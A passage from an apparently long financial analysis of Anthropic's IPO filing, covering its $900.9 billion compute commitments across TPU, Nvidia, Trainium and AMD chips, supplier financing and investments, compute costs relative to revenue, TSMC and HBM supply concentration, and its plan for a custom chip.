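The 10 November version raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The final prospectus kept that figure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

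Souissi finds that $186.2 billion of the official total is conditional or cancellable, which leaves $714.7 billion that Anthropic can't easily avoid paying. The total also leaves out agreements without a fixed amount, which Souissi estimates at $150 billion to $175 billion. The further TPU capacity makes up $125 billion to $150 billion of that. The remaining $25 billion or so may be AMD's agreement, since Souissi puts that at more than $20 billion. If Anthropic paid for everything, it would spend between $1.05 trillion and $1.08 trillion.

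An earlier press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at $200 billion over five years, far above the minimum in any version of the filing. Zinner doesn't treat the filing as correcting that report, because the two figures may cover different agreements. The minimum and the further TPU capacity together come to between $246 billion and $271 billion, so a reporter who knew of both contracts, or of an early version of them, could easily have arrived at $200 billion.

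The payments are spread over nearly two decades. About $70.7 billion was due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That leaves about $449 billion for 2031 to 2045. The cloud contracts all end by April 2036, so the payments in the last years are probably mostly for site rent and power, which don't commit Anthropic to one designer's chips.

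### The commitments by chip family

Anthropic groups its commitments by supplier, so any division by chip family is approximate. The next table assigns each of the five largest agreements in the total to the chip family it mainly pays for.

| Chip family | Agreements counted | Amount | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Google's minimum, Broadcom | $282.5 billion | Another $125 to $150 billion outside the total; some of Google's money may buy other services |
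| Nvidia GPU | Microsoft's minimum, SpaceXAI's ceiling | $167.7 billion | Either side can cancel the SpaceXAI agreements; Lambda, Nscale and CoreWeave would add to the amount |
| Trainium | Amazon's minimum | $110.0 billion | Part of it pays for Graviton |
| AMD GPU | None | $0 | More than $20 billion if the agreement becomes firm |
| Not assigned | Rest of the $900.9 billion | About $341 billion | Includes sites, power and smaller suppliers |

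The last row assumes that Anthropic counted all five agreements at the amounts shown. It had already spent part of the SpaceXAI money by 30 September, so the unassigned amount may be somewhat larger. Either way, more than a third of the total has no clear chip family. At least $34.9 billion of the unassigned amount is for Lambda, and most of that will probably pay for Nvidia's GPUs.

TPUs account for about half of the money that can be assigned to a chip family, Nvidia's GPUs for 30% and Trainium for 20%. The effective number of chip families is therefore about 2.6. That number would fall to about 2.2 if the SpaceXAI agreements ended at the first opportunity.

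Epoch AI estimates that Trainium accounted for about half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025. The contracts suggest that TPUs will overtake Trainium, although comparing the contracts in dollars somewhat exaggerates the change. A cloud contract covers buildings, power and staff as well as chips, while an equipment lease may cover only the chips. The contracts also span different periods, and Anthropic can spend more than the minimum with Amazon.

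### Paying Broadcom's rent with notes

Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent. The exhibits that Rijo examined explicitly rule out Broadcom lending cash, so Anthropic can use the loan only to rent Broadcom's equipment.

The interest rate is 9% a year, or 13% for notes issued during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. Every quarter, Broadcom adds the interest to the debt instead of collecting it in cash, so Anthropic then owes interest on that amount too.

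At 9% a year, the quarterly rate is 2.25%. After *n* quarters, a note for an amount *P* has therefore grown to

*P* × 1.0225<sup>*n*</sup>

At 9% annual interest, compounded quarterly, a $1 billion note grows by $22.5 million in the first quarter. After five years, Anthropic would owe about $1.56 billion, or about $1.90 billion at 13%. A five-year lease would have ended by then, so Anthropic would be repaying the rent on chips it no longer had.

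A loan like this is useful to a company that needs its cash for something else. Anthropic made the agreement nearly eight months before the IPO, when it couldn't be sure of raising so much money from the public. Souissi lists the whole $42 billion as undrawn. Anthropic now has plenty of cash and little reason to borrow at 9%, so it may never use the notes.

Dina (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* that Anthropic warned of potential conflicts of interest, and quotes a description of the loan as "a concentrated bet". A conflict could arise because Broadcom, as a lender, wants Anthropic to be careful with money but, as a lessor, wants it to rent more TPUs, even when Trainium or AMD's chips would be a better buy.

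Broadcom also guarantees part of the debt that finances TPUs leased by Anthropic. Park puts this debt at $71 billion and names the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone as the arrangers, while Cape Fear Advisors found $35 billion. The difference between the two figures equals a preliminary second financing of $36 billion that Park also mentions, so the higher figure probably includes money that nobody had yet lent.

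Broadcom's guarantee covers the safest part of the debt. Park describes it as a backstop on the chips' residual value, in which Broadcom makes up some of the loss if the used chips are worth less than the lenders expected. The lenders can then rely on Broadcom's credit instead of Anthropic's. But Anthropic is one of the largest users of TPUs, and if it suddenly moved away from them, the chips that Broadcom has guaranteed could lose value.

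### Google's and Amazon's investments

Google and Amazon have financed Anthropic since 2023, and both agreed to invest more at about the time they signed their current supply contracts. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10.0 billion of non-voting preferred shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and Amazon bought about $5.0 billion under one signed in April.

Souissi lists the same amounts but places them in Series H, Anthropic's funding round in May. Anthropic said then that the round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon. The Series H payments were probably second payments rather than the same ones. In April, Amazon had promised up to $25 billion in connection with Anthropic's ten-year cloud commitment, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. Two payments of $5 billion plus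 the $15 billion still available from Amazon equal that total, while a single payment would leave it $5 billion short. If so, Google has put in $30 billion in 2026, including its purchase of shares alongside the IPO, rather than the $20 billion Souissi counts.

Amazon has yet to provide $15 billion, which it will invest in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. If Anthropic took up Amazon's capacity more slowly because it preferred another chip, it might have to wait longer for the money.

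Google originally offered up to $20 billion more, available until December 2030. The limit fell to $10 billion when Google bought shares alongside the IPO. Anthropic can draw on the money only if it meets revenue targets for the preceding 12 months and certain conditions in its computing agreements with other companies. It redacted the targets but says it has always exceeded them. Google can defer the money if revenue falls short, so the arrangement is better for funding growth than for surviving a slump.

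Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans. These were supposed to convert into shares, but that would have taken Amazon's holding above its 12% cap. Google's cap is 14.99%, and each company can waive its own. When the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to deduct what it is owed from its payments to Anthropic under their commercial agreements and collect the rest.

Amazon is unlikely to want the loans repaid in cash. They give it a claim on about 1.84 billion shares, worth about $152.8 billion at the offer price of $83, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Cash would be the better choice only if the share price fell below about $3.40.

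Amazon valued all its holdings in Anthropic at $238.7 billion on 30 September, more than twice the minimum Anthropic must spend with Amazon, as Cape Fear Advisors point out. A rise of a few percent in Anthropic's value is therefore worth more to Amazon than most of a year's payments under the cloud contract. This gives Amazon a strong reason to deliver Trainium capacity on time, but it also means Amazon gains when Anthropic succeeds with another company's chips.

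### Shares for the other suppliers

Microsoft and Nvidia first agreed to invest in Anthropic in November 2025, alongside the Azure agreement. Microsoft promised up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* says "a portion" of this money arrived in the February 2026 funding round.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that seven companies had bought another $26.0 billion of its shares alongside the IPO, at the price the public paid. According to Souissi, Google and Nvidia paid $10.0 billion each, AMD paid $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory maker Micron paid $1.0 billion each, and the foundry TSMC paid $0.5 billion. Nvidia's purchase may partly fulfil its earlier promise.

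Nvidia is unusual in this group because its chips reach Anthropic through other companies. Investing in Anthropic helps Nvidia keep a customer that could otherwise do more of its work on TPUs and Trainium, though the reported terms don't oblige Anthropic to use Nvidia's chips in return.

All seven bought non-voting Class N shares, whose holders Anthropic describes as "primarily strategic business partners". These become voting shares only when sold to an unaffiliated third party. About 43% of the company's capital is now non-voting, according to Souissi. Suppliers therefore can't outvote other shareholders on which chips to buy. Their influence comes from the contracts and from the conditions on money Anthropic has yet to receive.

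### Is the money circular?

Critics of the AI industry's finances worry that suppliers are paying for their own sales. A chip or cloud company invests in an AI developer, the developer spends the money on the investor's products, and the investor reports higher sales. The investor's share price then rises, and it can afford to invest again. In the late 1990s, makers of telephone equipment similarly lent money to new network companies to buy their equipment. Many of those customers failed, and the lenders lost both the loans and the sales.

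Souissi lists Google, Amazon, Broadcom, Microsoft and AMD as companies that both finance Anthropic and sell to it, which lends weight to the criticism. Zinner notes that Google, Amazon and Microsoft also pay for Claude, for their own use or for their products. Amazon reported that its cloud customers had committed to about $578 billion of future spending at 30 September, and Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19% of that. The $578 billion is therefore weaker evidence of broad demand, because part of it was promised by a company that Amazon helped to finance.

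The Broadcom notes are the purest case, because Broadcom would pay out no cash. It would record rent and receive the tenant's promise to pay. Google's purchase of shares is different because Anthropic receives cash, which it could spend on Trainium or on salaries.

The best reply to the criticism is that the suppliers' money would cover only a small part of Anthropic's commitments. The five sellers and Nvidia put in about $54.5 billion in 2026, including both spring payments from Google and Amazon but excluding whatever Microsoft and Nvidia invested in February. If Anthropic also drew all $67 billion still available from Google, Amazon and Broadcom, the total would be $121.5 billion, compared with about $460 billion in commitments to the five sellers. Roughly three-quarters of the money for those commitments would have to come from customers and other investors, and Anthropic would have to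 repay any Broadcom notes with interest.

Anthropic does not depend on new money from its suppliers to make the next year's payments. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received about $91.6 billion from the public offering, before fees. The total, about $223.5 billion, is more than three times the $70.7 billion due within 12 months, although some of the September cash came from suppliers and Anthropic has other costs. That total is about half of what it expects to incur by the end of 2030.

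The suppliers' investments concentrate risk, although they don't make Anthropic's demand for computing fictitious. If demand for Claude fell short of expectations, Amazon could lose a large customer and much of the value of its Anthropic shares in the same year, and Broadcom could lose rent while having to honor its guarantees. The owners of Anthropic's data centers would also suffer, because they borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay. Such promises mostly stay off the balance sheet until the equipment or capacity is delivered. The European Central Bank estimated in November that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, according to EconoTimes, and warned that these can act like debt. It cited parallels with the dot-com and subprime bubbles but didn't conclude that AI is in a bubble.

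### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, raises a simpler objection, which would apply even if no supplier had invested in Anthropic. The company has committed to paying for years of computing, but its customers can leave at any time. If demand slowed, Anthropic would still owe the same amount, and its margins would shrink.

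Having four chip families helps Anthropic work around a late delivery or a faulty chip, but it gives little protection if demand falls, because Anthropic would have to pay for idle machines of every kind. The right to cancel is more valuable in that case. The only large agreements known to offer it on convenient terms are those with SpaceXAI and, for undelivered capacity, Microsoft. This right applies mainly to Nvidia's GPUs. Anthropic would probably cut those first in a slump, even if they were the best chips for some of its work, because it would still have to pay for the TPUs and Trainium.

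Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended committing to computing capacity early at the DealBook Summit in December 2025. He said Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. The company loses customers to competitors if it buys too little and may be unable to pay if it buys too much. He said it therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts.

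A plan like that still leaves about a one in ten chance that growth falls below it, if the forecasts are sound. Growth is hard to forecast for a company whose revenue for the first nine months of the year rose from $2.5 billion in 2025 to $33.2 billion in 2026. Amodei was also speaking before Anthropic signed its current contracts with Google, Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and AMD. He explained how the company meant to decide on such commitments, but his remarks can't show whether it followed that rule when it made them.

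## What the accounts show about computing costs

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, about twice its revenue of $1.16 billion. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion, or 55% of its $16.29 billion in revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) takes these figures from the 26 October version of the filing.

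Computing is Anthropic's largest operating expense, but it accounts for little of the company's $80.7 billion net loss. About $72.4 billion of the loss came about because notes and similar instruments that Anthropic had sold to investors became more valuable as the company did. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss, although Anthropic paid no cash.

### From $2.51 to 48 cents

In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. By the second quarter of 2026, it spent 48 cents. The table combines Parekh's figures with those in Sacra's profile of Anthropic (2026) and fills some gaps by subtraction. The third-quarter figures come from the 2 November version of the filing and are unaudited.

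| Quarter | Revenue, 2025 | Compute, 2025 | Compute as share of revenue | Revenue, 2026 | Compute, 2026 | Compute as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | 251% | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | 72% |
| Second | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | 177% | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | 48% |
| Third | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | 148% | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 58% |

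Anthropic's computing costs fell relative to revenue up to June 2026. Zinner reports that Anthropic attributes this to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, revenue grew 14-fold while computing costs grew less than fourfold. Much of the computing cost was fixed, so the cost per dollar of revenue fell as customers used more of the capacity, which could have happened with one chip family or with four.

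### Research and serving customers

Downing reports an estimate that less than a third of the $8.95 billion went on serving customers, which would put that cost under $3.0 billion, or at most 18% of revenue. Most of the bill went on research and development.

The serving share has to be an estimate because the same accelerators can be used for both serving and research. Downing's summary doesn't give the method. Companies usually record how many accelerator-hours each job uses and divide the cost in proportion, but they also have to decide how to assign the cost of spare capacity. Suppose a company has 100 accelerators, and its customers need 25 of them on average and 40 at the busiest hour. Researchers use any that customers don't need. If the company divides the cost by hours used, serving accounts for 25% of the bill. If it charges serving for all the accelerators it must keep available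 for customers, the share is 40%. The company also has to decide whether to count free users as customers.

The 85% profit margin highlighted in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* provides a rough check on Downing's figure. If the margin is the share of revenue left after paying for the computing that serves customers, that computing cost about $2.4 billion in the half-year, or 27% of the computing bill, which is consistent with Downing's figure.

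Outsiders can also estimate the margin by comparing the cost of producing tokens with the price customers pay. SemiAnalysis estimated on 1 May that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38% to more than 70%, and later put it above 85% for one model, Opus 4.8, according to Research & Development World. These estimates are also consistent with the accounts, although the margin on one model is weak evidence of the average.

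The split limits how much Anthropic can gain from cheaper chips for serving. Serving every customer for 10% less would save it under $300 million in a half-year. But a chip that is cheap for inference could also reduce the research costs that come from reinforcement-learning rollouts.

### The third quarter of 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter and its computing bill by 78%. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. In the 2 November version of the filing, it attributes the loss primarily to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

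The loss is a poor measure of what the short-term capacity cost, because it includes the non-cash donation charge. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even after paying for the capacity. Its operations also brought in roughly $2.7 billion of cash in the quarter, based on the difference between the six-month and nine-month totals.

The adjusted operating margin, which excludes donations and stock-based pay, is more useful. It fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the short-term computing, Nolan reports. Adjusted profit still rose slightly in dollars. Bloomberg had reported an adjusted margin of 11% in October, according to Mowshowitz, so the final figure was better than that report had led investors to expect.

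Most of the capacity probably came from SpaceX, judging by its "Customer B" revenue and the terms of the two companies' agreements. SpaceX's IPO filing, which Willison quotes, gives a fee of $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter, for the agreements signed in May. Later deals between the two companies could account for the rest. These agreements are in practice short-term commitments because either side can end them early.

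SpaceX charged a reduced fee in May and June while it was adding capacity, which probably made the second quarter look unusually good and the third look worse by comparison. If Anthropic recorded the whole $5.0 billion under compute and infrastructure, the rest of that category cost about $4.9 billion in the third quarter, less than the second-quarter total of $5.6 billion. That spending is unlikely to have fallen, because Anthropic was adding capacity under its long contracts. More likely, the second-quarter total already included some short-term capacity at a lower price.

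### Why Anthropic bought it

Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) treats the purchase of computing capacity as a problem of timing. An AI company can have customers ready to pay before its cheaper contracted capacity is available, and may rent at a higher price in the meantime. Similarly, according to Nolan, Anthropic expects Anthropic Direct to let it replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity.

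However, the gap wasn't closing by the end of the year. Anthropic was still adding expensive capacity faster than its long-term contracts could replace it. Its short-term computing cost an average of about $1.7 billion a month in the third quarter, while its SpaceX agreements alone were due to cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrived in December.

Short-term capacity can be profitable even at a higher price. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned at least $5.40 for every dollar it spent on serving customers. If short-term capacity cost 50% more for the same work, Anthropic would still earn at least $3.60 per dollar, provided it used the capacity to serve customers it would otherwise have turned away. Anthropic hasn't said how much of this capacity served customers rather than research, which brings in no revenue at first.

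It is also uncertain whether there were enough such customers. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calls the slower growth in the third quarter the biggest open question about the company's finances. Mowshowitz points to stronger competition, poor reception of several Claude models and a possible seasonal dip. Anthropic signed the first SpaceX agreements in May, during a quarter in which revenue grew by 144%, and may have expected more demand than it got. But if the shortage held back sales, Anthropic should have bought more capacity.

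The size of the premium is unknown, since Anthropic says only that short-term capacity costs "significantly more", but a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. If computing had stayed at 48% of revenue, the third-quarter bill would have been about $8.2 billion instead of $9.9 billion. If the whole $1.7 billion difference were a premium, Anthropic would have paid about 50% more for short-term capacity than the $3.3 billion that comparable long-term capacity would have cost.

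Price cuts and discounts also raised the ratio of computing costs to revenue, by reducing revenue about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back would lower the ratio from 58% to 56%, so the price cuts and discounts explain about a fifth of the increase. Anthropic may also have done more research. Both changes would make the premium smaller than 50%, but it could be larger if the rest of Anthropic's computing became cheaper relative to revenue.

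### Did having several chip families help?

Anthropic could use SpaceX's GPUs quickly because Claude already ran on Nvidia's chips. In that sense, the purchase supports Anthropic's claim that using several chip families gives it access to more capacity.

But a company that used only Nvidia's GPUs could have bought the same machines. The purchase shows the value of supporting the chips that the largest number of independent sellers own, rather than the value of supporting four families. Trainium and TPUs helped indirectly, because without them Anthropic would have needed even more Nvidia GPUs. AMD's chips can't have made much difference, because Anthropic was probably using few of them.

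The purchase also shows that Anthropic ran short of computing capacity and needed billions of dollars more, however well its software allocated the work. It presumably would have rented Trainium or TPU capacity if Amazon or Google had offered enough at a lower price. Anthropic still paid a premium when capacity was scarce, despite having more than one possible supplier.

Buyers in many markets pay more when they can't wait, so a premium for short notice doesn't prove that Anthropic's strategy of using several chip families failed. Anthropic might have paid SpaceX even more without Trainium or TPUs to fall back on, but testing that would require seeing the offers it turned down. So far, the evidence that Anthropic ran short of computing capacity, which includes its own account of the quarter, is stronger than the evidence that using several chip families lowered the price.

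### What a 10% saving would be worth

A 10% cut in computing costs would have saved Anthropic about $895 million in the first half of 2026. That would have turned its $693 million operating loss into a profit of about $202 million. Adjusted operating income would have risen from $1.6 billion to about $2.5 billion, and the adjusted margin from 10% to about 15%. A 7.7% cut would have been enough to break even.

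Anthropic could save 10% by moving 40% of its work to chips that do it for a quarter less. That is a large shift, and Anthropic's minimum commitments would keep much of the saving out of the accounts in the short term. The company would more likely get more work from the same spending. If each unit of computing cost 10% less, the same budget would buy 11% more computing, which could be worth more than $895 million to a company that is turning customers away.

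Anthropic's accounts don't give a cost for each chip family, so readers can't use them to work out how much the mix has saved. Computing costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026, but revenue growth affected that ratio far more than any plausible saving from the mix. If the mix cut computing costs by 10% in the first half of 2026, they would still have been only 61% of revenue without it.

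To judge whether using four chip families saves money, investors would need more than a cost for each family. They would also need to know what the same work would have cost on the other families, since a low bill for Trainium might only mean that Anthropic runs easier jobs on it. And they would have to subtract from any savings the cost of porting and testing Claude on every family, much of which Anthropic presumably records as pay for engineers rather than as computing.

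## The factories and memory makers behind all four families

Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD compete to supply Anthropic with accelerators, but TSMC almost certainly makes the main processors for all four. All four also buy HBM from the same three companies: SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. If one designer's chip is late, Anthropic can try to get more from the other three, but a long stoppage at TSMC would hold up new chips from all of them.

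### From wafer to server

A foundry starts with a silicon wafer 30 centimeters across. Over several months, its machines print patterns on the wafer and add or remove thin layers of material, until the wafer holds dozens of large processors. The machines can print only about 8.6 square centimeters at once, which limits the size of a single piece of silicon, or die. Designers who want a larger processor have to join two or more dies, as Nvidia did with the two in its Blackwell GPU.

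Memory makers produce HBM separately. They stack eight or more thin memory chips and connect them with thousands of vertical wires that run through the silicon.

Advanced packaging then joins the processor dies to the HBM. TSMC's main method, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), places the dies and memory stacks side by side on a base with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry. An HBM3E stack, the type in most current accelerators, has 1,024 data connections, and its successor, HBM4, has 2,048. A processor with eight HBM4 stacks therefore needs more than 16,000 data connections.

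Mistakes at this stage are expensive because they can ruin good processors and good memory together. If a package has two dies and eight memory stacks, and each of the ten attaches correctly 99% of the time, only about 90% of the packages will work.

Server makers mount the finished packages on boards, add power, cooling and networking, and test the racks. The table shows who does each job for one recent chip from each family.

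| Chip family | Recent chip | Foundry and packaging | HBM per chip | Known HBM makers | Server assemblers (examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium | Trainium3 | Almost certainly TSMC | 144 GB | Undisclosed | Wiwynn |
| TPU | Ironwood | TSMC | 192 GB | Undisclosed | Celestica |
| Nvidia GPU | B200 | TSMC | Up to 192 GB | SK hynix, Micron | Foxconn, Quanta |
| AMD GPU | MI355X | TSMC | 288 GB | Samsung, Micron | Supermicro, Dell |

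Trainium3's manufacturer is the least certain. Amazon presented the chip as a 3-nanometer product in December 2025 but didn't say who makes it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025). The article lists TSMC, Marvell and Intel as earlier makers of Amazon's data-center chips. Marvell has no factories and relies on foundries, mainly TSMC. Penchan's *Compute and supply chain* reports that TSMC makes almost all Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs on its advanced processes, and that the chips then go through CoWoS packaging. Penchan's site is a personal one, but most industry reporting agrees with it. Ramaswamy's *TSMC Is Critical for AI, and Its Shares Are on Sale* also describes Nvidia as dependent on TSMC.

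The next-generation chips, Nvidia's Rubin and AMD's MI455X (due in Anthropic's Helios racks), also come from TSMC and use HBM4 memory.

### How few suppliers there are

TSMC took about 70% of the world's foundry revenue in late 2025, and Samsung, in second place, took about 7%. These figures include simple chips for cars and appliances, and TSMC's share of advanced AI accelerators is much higher. Anthropic's largest contracts were spread across an effective number of about 2.6 chip families, but the effective number of foundries is one if TSMC makes the processors for all of them.

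The HBM market is a little less concentrated. In mid-2025, SK hynix had roughly 60% of revenue, and Samsung and Micron had about 20% each, which gives an effective number of about 2.3 suppliers. These shares can shift quickly when a maker's new product passes or fails a large customer's tests.

All HBM is made in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, according to the daily newsletter Memorandum, although one of the makers, Micron, is American. Micron makes memory chips in Taiwan and Japan, and TSMC makes the bottom layer of SK hynix's HBM4 stacks. A disruption in Taiwan could therefore reduce the supply of memory as well as processors.

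HBM production is hard to expand quickly because HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory. New factories take years to build, and customers have already reserved much of what they will produce. On 28 October 2026, SK hynix said it had signed long-term supply agreements with 14 major customers, covering at least half of its total production capacity in 2027 and 2028 (전, 2026, *앤트로픽, 상장 앞두고 ‘HBM 공급 제약’ 명시...SK하이닉스 등 3사 거명*). The agreements usually run for five years. Prices can move with the market within an agreed range, so even customers with contracts may have to pay more in a shortage.

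### Anthropic's warnings to investors

In the 26 October version of the filing, Anthropic warned that memory makers might not expand fast enough to meet demand. *앤트로픽 “삼성·SK하이닉스 등 HBM 공급 부족 우려”…상장신청서에 명시* (서, 2026) reports that Anthropic named SK hynix, Samsung and Micron as the makers of most HBM and other high-performance memory. A large customer or competitor could sign an exclusive contract with a manufacturer or reserve most of its capacity. The manufacturer could also change its strategy or give more of its output to someone else. Anthropic kept the warning about the three memory makers in the 10 November version.

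Anthropic also warns that geopolitical tension, an earthquake or a typhoon could badly disrupt the supply of advanced chips from TSMC, and it considers the new factories outside Taiwan too early in their development to reduce the dependence on Taiwan soon. *Anthropic遞交IPO上市申請 文件指晶片集中台灣具重大風險* (翁, 2026), a report for Taiwan's public broadcaster, highlighted this warning. The geopolitical danger is mainly that China claims Taiwan and hasn't ruled out taking it by force, as Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* explains.

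According to 서, Anthropic disclosed that it had sometimes failed to get enough chips on time because TSMC couldn't meet demand. Anthropic has used more than one chip family for years, so this is good evidence that using chips from several designers doesn't protect it from a shortage at the foundry.

Anthropic also worries that rivals could get large amounts of computing more cheaply if they design their own chips, run their own data centers or sign exclusive deals with hardware makers. Google is the clearest example, since it develops both the TPU and the Gemini models that compete with Claude.

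### Direct leasing and memory

*Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* (Chen, 2026) treats direct leasing as a third main source of computing risk, alongside TSMC and HBM. The equipment Anthropic leases under Anthropic Direct includes accelerators, general-purpose processors and HBM.

Direct leasing makes Anthropic responsible for more of the timing. When it rents from a cloud company, that company has to get the chips and the building ready together. If Anthropic leases them separately and a memory shortage delays the racks by six months, it could owe rent on an empty hall, depending on the terms of each lease.

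Korean reporters differ on how directly Anthropic deals with the memory makers. 이 (2026), in *[앤트로픽, 상장] "HBM도 직접 조달"…증권신고서에 삼성·SK하이닉스 협상 거명*, reports that Anthropic obtains HBM directly along with its AI chips and describes the company as a final buyer that can influence demand. 전 describes HBM as part of the equipment that Anthropic leases. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, which suggests that it leases equipment rather than buying it. Anthropic could still negotiate directly for memory and have a designer or lessor put it into the machines.

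A semiconductor industry source said AI companies approach memory makers directly to get around supply bottlenecks at the GPU companies. The source expected such deals to become more common but said they didn't yet involve large volumes.

Anthropic has also brought these suppliers in as shareholders. Micron, Samsung and SK hynix joined its Series H funding round in May as "strategic infrastructure partners", and Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, reports that the aim was to secure supplies of memory and processors. Owning shares gives a supplier a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, but a supply contract with fixed quantities would protect Anthropic much better. TSMC's $500 million purchase of Anthropic shares is unlikely to put Anthropic ahead of its main rival, OpenAI. Parekh, citing *Nikkei Asia*, reports that TSMC's board approved up to $500 million for OpenAI at the same meeting.

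### The arithmetic of a shared foundry

Suppose that each of the four designers has a 5% chance every year of failing to deliver any new chips, and that the failures are independent. The chance that all four fail in the same year is

0.05<sup>4</sup> = 0.00000625

or about six times in a million years. Now add a 2% yearly chance that the foundry they share stops for long enough to halt deliveries from all of them. The chance that Anthropic gets no new chips becomes

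0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.020006

or about once in 50 years. That is 3,200 times as likely, and nearly all of the risk comes from the foundry. A fifth designer that used the same foundry would make almost no difference, since the total can't fall below 2%.

The percentages are invented, and real failures are rarely complete. But the example also shows why using several designers can make sense even if they share a foundry. At least one designer would fail in about one year in five. In nine-tenths of those years, the foundry would still be working, and usually only one designer would have failed. The four families protect Anthropic well against these common, limited failures, but hardly at all against a rare foundry failure that would stop all four.

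If TSMC stopped production, the accelerators Anthropic already uses would keep running and Claude would stay online. For a while, racks would keep arriving, built with chips that had already left the factory. But Anthropic would lose growth, which matters a great deal because it expects most of its contracted capacity after 2026. Its competitors would have the same problem, so those with the most machines already installed would gain an advantage.

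How long a stoppage lasts depends partly on its cause. After Taiwan's strongest earthquake in 25 years, in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its manufacturing equipment working again within ten hours. A blockade or a war could stop shipments for months or years. The factories outside Taiwan would help only if the rest of the production chain were also outside Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona plant produced its first Blackwell wafer for Nvidia in October 2025, but the dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

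### Which risks the four families spread

Using four chip families protects Anthropic most against problems that start with one designer. If AMD delays the MI450 series, TSMC can keep making Trainium chips and TPUs. A flaw in Nvidia's design doesn't affect AMD's. If Google raises its prices or keeps more TPUs for itself, Anthropic can shift work to other designers' chips, as far as its existing contracts and their spare supply allow.

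The designers also compete for TSMC's production. If Nvidia reserves more of the CoWoS capacity, fewer packages may be left for Amazon or AMD. Using all four families helps Anthropic because it can buy from whichever designer secured the capacity. But Anthropic can't increase the number of packages TSMC makes, and the designer with chips to sell can charge more.

A memory shortage works in much the same way. Anthropic could favor the designer with the best HBM contracts or a chip that needs less memory. An MI355X uses twice as much HBM as a Trainium3, so a given amount of memory supplies half as many AMD chips. But inference benefits from memory, so a fleet of chips with less of it may serve fewer customers. If all three memory makers fall short, the industry will get fewer accelerators, and Anthropic will have to outbid other buyers to keep its share.

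Electric power is a separate limit that applies to every chip family. If a site's grid connection is a year late, Anthropic gains nothing by switching its order from TPUs to Trainium. A more efficient chip helps somewhat, because it can do more work with the available power. Spreading data centers over several regions protects against a local grid failure, but Anthropic could do that with a single chip family.

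### Anthropic's own chip

Anthropic confirmed on 5 August 2026 that it planned to develop its own AI chip. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the company would design the processor together with its future language models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026).

Designing the chip and the model together avoids paying for hardware the model can't use. Suppose engineers want to place 200 gigabytes of parameters and working data on each chip. A chip with 192 gigabytes is slightly too small, so they must split the model over more chips, which spend more time communicating. One with 288 gigabytes leaves almost a third of its expensive memory empty. Anthropic could order a chip with the right amount. But designers must settle such details long before the chip reaches a data center, and researchers may have changed the model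 by then.

Martindale describes the project as an inference chip, while SiliconANGLE calls that purpose likely. Inference would be a sensible first goal because it is easier than training to move between chips.

Anthropic had begun hiring before the announcement. Park reports that in June it recruited Clive Chan, who had been the second hardware engineer on OpenAI's chip program. His title at Anthropic, "perplexity per picojoule", is a joke about getting good predictions from very little energy. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. In August the company was looking for more processor designers and verification experts, which suggests the work was still at an early stage.

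### Claude's part in the design

The best-documented part of Claude's role is verification, which means checking that a chip design does what its engineers intended. SiliconANGLE reports that one of Anthropic's job postings describes simulations in which Claude can learn to test new chip designs, with particular emphasis on formal verification, where engineers use software to try to prove mathematically that part of a chip behaves correctly for every possible input.

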